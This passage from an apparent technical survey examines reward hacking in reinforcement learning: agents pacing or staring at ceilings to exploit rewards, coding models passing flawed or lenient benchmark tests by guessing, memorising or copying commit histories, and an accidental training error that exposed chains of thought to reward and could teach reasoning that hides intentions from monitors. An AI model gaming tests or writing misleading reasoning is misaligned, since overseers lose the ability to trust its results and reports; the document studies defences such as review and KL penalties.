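| Nothing | 35.1% |
| Critic | 40.5% |
| Trajectory analyser | 43.1% |
| Both | 45.2% |

Training on the generated reward without review left the agent slightly worse than the clone it started from. The critic added 5.4 percentage points on its own but only 2.1 when the analyser was already in use. The table has no error ranges, so the smaller gain could be noise.

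The critic didn't find the loopholes that the agent exploited. The first reward encouraged the agent to keep moving, so it walked back and forth. The analyser saw this in the recordings, and the designer changed the reward to favour new places. The designer later added a penalty for having lava in view, and the agent learned to stare at the ceiling or the floor. Another revision limited how far the agent could look up or down, and the agent then turned away from lava and kept searching.

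A short calculation could have revealed the risk of back-and-forth walking. To keep the numbers reasonable, Li and colleagues fixed every hint at 0.1 points and the goal at 1 point. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collects the hint at every step earns 0.1/0.01 = 10 points over a long episode, ten times the value of the goal. Their critic could in principle do this arithmetic, but its instructions were about the code, not about what different policies would earn. It was also another copy of the model that wrote the reward, so it may well have missed the same problems.

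Other automatic reviewers test the reward on recorded behaviour. One method in BIRD, called CARD, keeps recordings from earlier rounds and checks that a new reward scores the successes above the failures. While developing its own method, BIRD tried a similar check, which required each reward to score an expert policy above a random one. BIRD dropped the check after it rejected none of about 600 candidates. Almost any plausible reward will pass this test. A harder test would compare the expert with a policy that had learned to exploit a similar reward.

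### Tests as rewards for coding models

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write code. The model proposes a change to a program, and a computer runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, which is as sparse as the reward for a live plug. The tests can be long, though, and a mistake in them makes the reward function wrong.

A test can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. If a test requires a particular function name that the instructions don't mention, most attempts get a reward of 0. An attempt that uses the name, whether guessed or memorized, gets 1, so training reinforces guessing and memorization. If a test accepts incomplete solutions, training makes them more likely.

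The best evidence about how well people find such faults comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the bug report and the code but not the tests. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The developers who fixed each bug wrote the tests to check their own solution, not every possible one.

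*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a large manual review that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers, who had to pass a qualifying test, and gave each of 1,699 problems to three of them. The developers rated how clear the bug report was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of its three reviewers had a serious complaint, which eliminated 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI expected this rule to throw out some good problems, but wanted to be confident about those that remained.

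OpenAI reported a second review in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its o3 model had tried every problem 64 times, and the auditors selected 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

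- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the instructions didn't require. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the instructions described only one.
- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so this selection is a good way to find such tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed problems would be 16.4% of the benchmark.

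The selection would also leave out most problems whose tests accept incomplete solutions, because a model is likely to pass those tests. The 2024 review had a specific question about tests that reject good solutions, but reviewers could report tests that a model could game only in a general comments box. For training, tests that are too lenient may be more dangerous than tests that are too strict.

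The 2024 reviewers, who removed about 1,160 problems, may still have done well. If all of those problems were faulty and the later audit found every remaining fault, the reviewers caught roughly 93% of the faulty problems. The true figure must be lower, since some of the removed problems were fine and the audit covered only part of the set. Even a 93% detection rate left faults in about one in six of the problems they kept, because most of the original problems were faulty.

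OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

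These figures come from a benchmark for finished models, so they don't directly show how many faults there are in the tests that laboratories use for training. Those tests may be better or worse. For example, a laboratory might discard training problems that no attempt ever solves, which would remove many of the tests that are too strict but none that are too lenient.

### The replacement was faulty too

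In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

This time, an automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each problem and formed their own view before seeing any of the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken problems, or 34.1%. The real number could be higher, because nobody gave the other 445 problems the same scrutiny. One person audited the full set and estimated, in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even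 worse*, that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and the researcher did so in 4.1%. This is a reason to keep people involved in reviewing training tests, although it doesn't prove the engineers were right each time.

The best model's pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, the model must have passed broken problems amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may come from lenient tests, others from good guesses, and others from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that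 some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. If such a problem were used in training, its tests would reward a model for looking up the answer. The reviewer would find nothing wrong in the tests, because the fault is that the model can access the solution.

### Inside the laboratories

Laboratories also check their own graders and environments. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes two checks on evaluations. Software searches every transcript for cheating and for problems with the environment, and people examine every run that got the maximum score. Like the top-scoring episodes that ITERS shows its users, these runs are a good place to look for loopholes, although human review limited to them can miss a loophole that earns only part of the reward.

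A mistake in Anthropic's training went unnoticed for much longer. According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reward depends on that text, training can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes those signs harder to find.

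A reviewer could have read every line of the reward function without finding this error, because the error was in the inputs the training system passed to it. The same kind of problem occurs when an algorithm clips a large crash penalty without the designer knowing. A reviewer has to check a sample of the inputs the reward function receives during training, as well as the code.

Anthropic also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning in 2026. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary, attributes the pause to what the company found in its training data and the behaviour the data was teaching. So inspection caught something, but only after training had begun. Incidents like these show which faults can get past a laboratory's checks, but not how often they do, because outsiders don't know how many faulty graders the same checks have stopped.

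## Whether a starting policy from demonstrations limits the harm of a bad reward

Every kind of review described so far misses some flaws, so engineers will sometimes unknowingly train a policy on a bad reward. A cloned starting policy could limit the harm in three ways. It makes a sparse reward workable, so the designer can leave out the hints that often go wrong. It also behaves much like the demonstrator early in training, so it is unlikely to begin with an exploit such as circling in a lagoon. Finally, engineers can keep a copy of the clone and subtract reward when the learner's actions differ from the clone's.

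A sparse reward removes only the flaws that hints introduce. A robot that cracks the socket can still get the live-plug reward. Any protection against flaws like that has to come from the starting behaviour or the penalty.

### Starting near human behaviour

In an invented example, a robot makes one choice per episode. Normal behaviour earns 1 point, and an exploit that is worthless to the designer earns 10. The cloned policy chooses the exploit once in 1,000 attempts on average. Ankile and colleagues' humanoid made 134 practice attempts with the woolly ball. The exploit has a 13% chance of appearing at least once in that many attempts, and is almost certain to appear in 10,000 simulated ones. A short run on a real robot may therefore miss a flaw in the reward by chance.

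The probability of the exploit can grow quickly once the learner has found it. For example, a simple learner might multiply the probability of each choice by e^(0.01 × reward) at every update, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Updates | Attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 33 | 2% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 200 | over 99.9% |

Starting from demonstrations delays the exploit but doesn't prevent it. If the exploit were ten times rarer at first, the learner would need only about 26 more updates to reach the same point.

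*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that a starting policy limits the harm. It counts two reward functions as safe to swap if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. When the learner can reach every possible policy, only trivial pairs of rewards qualify. Designers therefore have to restrict the policies or limit the optimisation, and starting from demonstrations doesn't do either for long.

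In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan trained policies on flawed rewards in three of Pan and colleagues' simulated settings (traffic, the epidemic and insulin dosing). The learners started from cloned policies, apparently including those trained without a penalty. Without a penalty, the true reward fell far below the clone's in all three settings. Training lasted from about 1 million to 50 million steps, and even 1 million would take a robot about 28 hours at ten actions a second. The researchers had also tuned the training so that unpenalised learners would exploit the reward. The results therefore show that starting from a cloned policy can fail to limit the harm of a bad reward, but they don't measure how often this happens.

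Some of the methods described earlier pull the policy back towards the demonstrations, but they weren't designed to protect against a bad reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues' demonstration term fades on a fixed schedule. Huang and colleagues' penalty fades as the critic comes to rate the learner's actions above the clone's, and a critic trained on a flawed reward will give a successful exploit the higher rating.

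### A penalty for moving away

A lasting penalty usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the learner's action probabilities π are from the starting policy's, π₀. For a single choice, the learner maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. This means that r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) has to be the same for every action, which gives

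$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 1, the exploit in the example gets a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22.0, and normal behaviour gets 0.999 × e, or about 2.7, so the exploit has a probability of 89%. With β = 3, the weights are 0.028 and 1.394, and the exploit's probability is 2%. The simple learner passed through the β = 1 policy at about update 100 and the β = 3 policy at about update 33. With the penalty, the learner stops at the policy for its value of β, however long training continues.

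Because the penalty is logarithmic, it is surprisingly small for rare exploits. The penalty for always choosing the exploit is β × ln 1,000, or 6.9β, against a gain of 9 points. It only doubles if the exploit starts out a thousand times rarer. A bigger reward can also overwhelm a penalty that seemed strong enough, and the designer has to choose β without knowing how much reward the exploit will earn. If the exploit earned 30 points, for example, its probability would rise to 94% even with β = 3.

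A strong penalty also limits real improvement. Suppose the clone wiggles a stuck plug 10% of the time, and wiggling earns 2 points while pressing earns 1. The robot should always wiggle, but with β = 3 it does so only 13% of the time. A new technique that starts at 0.1% and earns 10 points would be used 2% of the time, the same as the exploit, because the formula takes into account only a technique's starting probability and reward.

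Language models show the same trade-off. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A heavier penalty suppressed this but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped when the learned reward was easy to exploit, but hurt when the reward was designed to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

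A sparse reward makes the penalty more useful. If a real success and an exploit both earn 1, the formula multiplies both by e^(1/β), so the ratio between them doesn't change. A clone that seats the plug in 50% of attempts and fools the detector in 0.1% would still fool it in about one rewarded attempt in 500 after training. This no longer holds if discounting favours the exploit because it is quicker.

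### Rare errors with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the written reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is not also heavy-tailed, such a policy ends up doing no better at the real task than the starting policy.

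To see how this is possible, suppose an error worth *t* points occurs with probability 1/*t*³ under the starting policy, and the learner raises that probability to 10/*t*.

| Size of the error | Probability at the start | Probability after training | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 10 | 0.15 |
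| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 10 | 0.0003 |

When the error is larger, the learner needs to trigger it less often, so the penalty is smaller. The proof for policies assumes that each action has a fixed result and that the return depends only on the final state. These assumptions fit a language model adding words to a reply better than a robot with noisy sensors. The proof also shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them.

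With milder errors, weakening the penalty can make the true value rise without limit. This happens if neither the error nor the true value is heavy-tailed, the two are independent, and the true value has no upper limit. In the one-step formula, e^((V+X)/β) splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), where V is the true value and X is the error, so the policy favours high true values just as strongly as it would without the error. But exploits often earn their extra reward by neglecting the job, which makes the error and the true value dependent. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

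They tested two reward models for language and found no clear sign of heavy tails. In one test, they searched for text that would get an unusually high reward. Producing the best of this text 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They didn't test control tasks, where the tail depends on the reward formula. A reward that is always 0 or 1 has no tail. The inverse-distance term in the plug formula is riskier. With its sign corrected, and with positions spread evenly around the target, the chance of a reward above *t* falls as 1/*t*³ until the small constant ε caps the reward. A faulty position reading near the target could produce an enormous reward. Clipping the reward would prevent this, but it can introduce a new flaw, as it did for the million-point crash penalty.

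### Penalising where the policy goes

On a robot, small changes in action can add up. Suppose the clone has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and the learner has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their choices at each step is only 0.004, but after 100 steps the clone has a 37% chance of still being in the safe state and the learner has a 13% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, in a broad family of penalties that compare only action probabilities, including KL, none can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In their insulin example, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the clone leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

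A limit on each correction to a frozen policy has a similar weakness, because the corrections can add up. If the limit is 1 millimetre a step, they could in principle move the gripper 19 centimetres over a 190-step episode, although the base policy would normally steer it back.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how much time the two policies spend in each situation, a state together with the action taken there. They assume that the written reward R̃ has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward R across the situations that the starting policy visits. The learner may change how often it visits those situations but may not enter new ones. Then

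$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

Here, J is the discounted average reward per step, μ is the share of time spent in each situation, and each σ is a reward's standard deviation under the starting policy. The left side is the improvement in the true reward. The right side is the improvement in the written reward minus a penalty that grows steeply for situations the starting policy rarely visits.

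In an invented example, the clone exploits the reward on 0.1% of steps, where the written reward is 10 and the true reward is −10. On all other steps the two rewards are equal, with +1 and −1 equally common. The correlation between the two rewards is still 0.82. The table compares, in standard deviations, two policies that both earn more written reward than the clone.

| Change in behaviour | Gain in written reward | Penalty | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
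|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits on 10% of steps | +0.94 | 1.80 | at least −1.05 | −0.94 |
| Earns +1 on 90% of ordinary steps | +0.76 | 0.46 | at least +0.37 | +0.76 |

The penalty correctly separates the two. But the designer needs to know ρ to set the penalty's strength, and measuring ρ requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some tasks no policy can achieve a guaranteed improvement, even though a better policy exists. The theorem still ensures that a policy with a positive score on the right-hand side is no worse than the clone.

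They tested several penalties in simulation. The true rewards below are medians of five runs, and numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Clone | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on situations | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
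| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Penalising actions prevented the collapse in all three settings, but clearly improved on the clone only in traffic. Penalising situations improved on the clone in all three, achieving about 85% of the possible gain in traffic and insulin dosing but only about a fifth in the epidemic, where the best version compared states alone and used KL divergence.

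These figures are the best case, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. In traffic, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of about −54, nearly as bad as no penalty. One at five times the best strength gave −1.85, losing much of the improvement. An engineer with only the written reward would not know whether the penalty was too weak or too strong.

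None of the clones came from teleoperation either. The traffic clone copied a standard model of human driving, the insulin clone copied a controller, and the epidemic clone copied a mixture of hand-written and real government policies. The tests are good evidence about penalties on control tasks, but they don't cover the faults that operators introduce into demonstrations.

### When the demonstrations are part of the problem

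A penalty for departing from the cloned policy preserves the demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones. The Maniformer team's policies, for example, reproduced most of their operators' detours. If the clone takes a detour 80% of the time and skipping it would raise the reward by 0.5, a policy trained with a penalty of β = 3 still takes the detour 77% of the time. An engineer who weakens the penalty to remove the detour also makes the policy more likely to exploit errors in the reward.

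The worst case is a fault that the demonstrations and the reward share. An operator who can't feel contact forces may press the plug too hard, and a reward for a live connection doesn't measure damage to the socket. Pressing more gently then earns no extra reward, and the penalty for departing from the clone discourages it. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee only rules out a result worse than the clone, which has the same fault, so someone has to notice the cracked sockets.

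The clone may also do things that the operator never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a learner can stay close to an imitation of a trusted policy without staying close to the trusted policy. If an operator never rams the socket but the clone does so 0.1% of the time, a learner that rams it 2% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.04 from the clone but an infinite one from the operator. The paper's formal result concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator. The limit on divergence from that imitator must be fairly tight to prevent the learner from getting near-maximal reward, and engineers can loosen it only extremely slowly as they add demonstrations.

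This conflicts with Wagenmaker and colleagues' posterior behaviour cloning, which deliberately gives some probability to actions missing from the demonstrations. In the earlier example, an action that the demonstrator never took in five visits got a probability of 1/7. If that policy makes up 10% of the mixture, the action starts at about 1.4%. If the action turns out to be the 10-point exploit, a penalty with β = 3 would let it grow to about 23%, instead of 2%. The extra coverage helps the learner find a useful wiggle, but it also lowers the penalty for every exploit in the same state. Wagenmaker and colleagues measured their method's success rates but didn't test it with flawed rewards, so the size of this risk in practice is unknown.

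### What early rollouts can hide

A good starting policy may also make a flawed reward harder for a reviewer to notice. This is an inference, not a measured result, but the simple learner shows how it could happen. At update 33, the robot uses the exploit in 2% of attempts, so a reviewer who watches 20 rollouts has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. That chance falls to about 18% by update 50, and by update 100 most of the rollouts would show the exploit. A reviewer who approves the reward at update 33 has mostly watched skill copied from the demonstrator, which is little evidence of what behavior the reward encourages.

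One way round this is to train a separate copy in simulation with no penalty, for much longer than the real robot will train, and compare its behaviour with the clone's. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, built a repair method around this kind of comparison:

1. Train a policy on the written reward.
2. Pair its trajectories with trajectories from a reference policy, such as a clone, and ask which one in each pair is better.
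3. Learn a correction to add to the written reward. Where the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the training favours lowering the score of the worse trajectory over raising the score of the better one.
4. Train on the corrected reward and repeat.

They tested this on the same traffic, epidemic and insulin settings, plus a small grid world, using reference policies so weak that none of the penalties they tried worked well. Repairing the reward led to better policies than penalising distance from the reference, although in traffic the method's advantage over the alternatives was not always statistically significant. The policies trained on the repaired reward also outperformed the reference in all four settings. The method still worked when the reference policy was random, so the demonstrations don't have to be good to be useful for comparison.

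The researchers simulated the human answers from the true reward, and a real reviewer would make more mistakes. They also ran each test only three times. As with ITERS, the learned correction makes the reward harder to read. In the insulin setting, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again, so even a repaired reward needs to be checked against rollouts from late in training.
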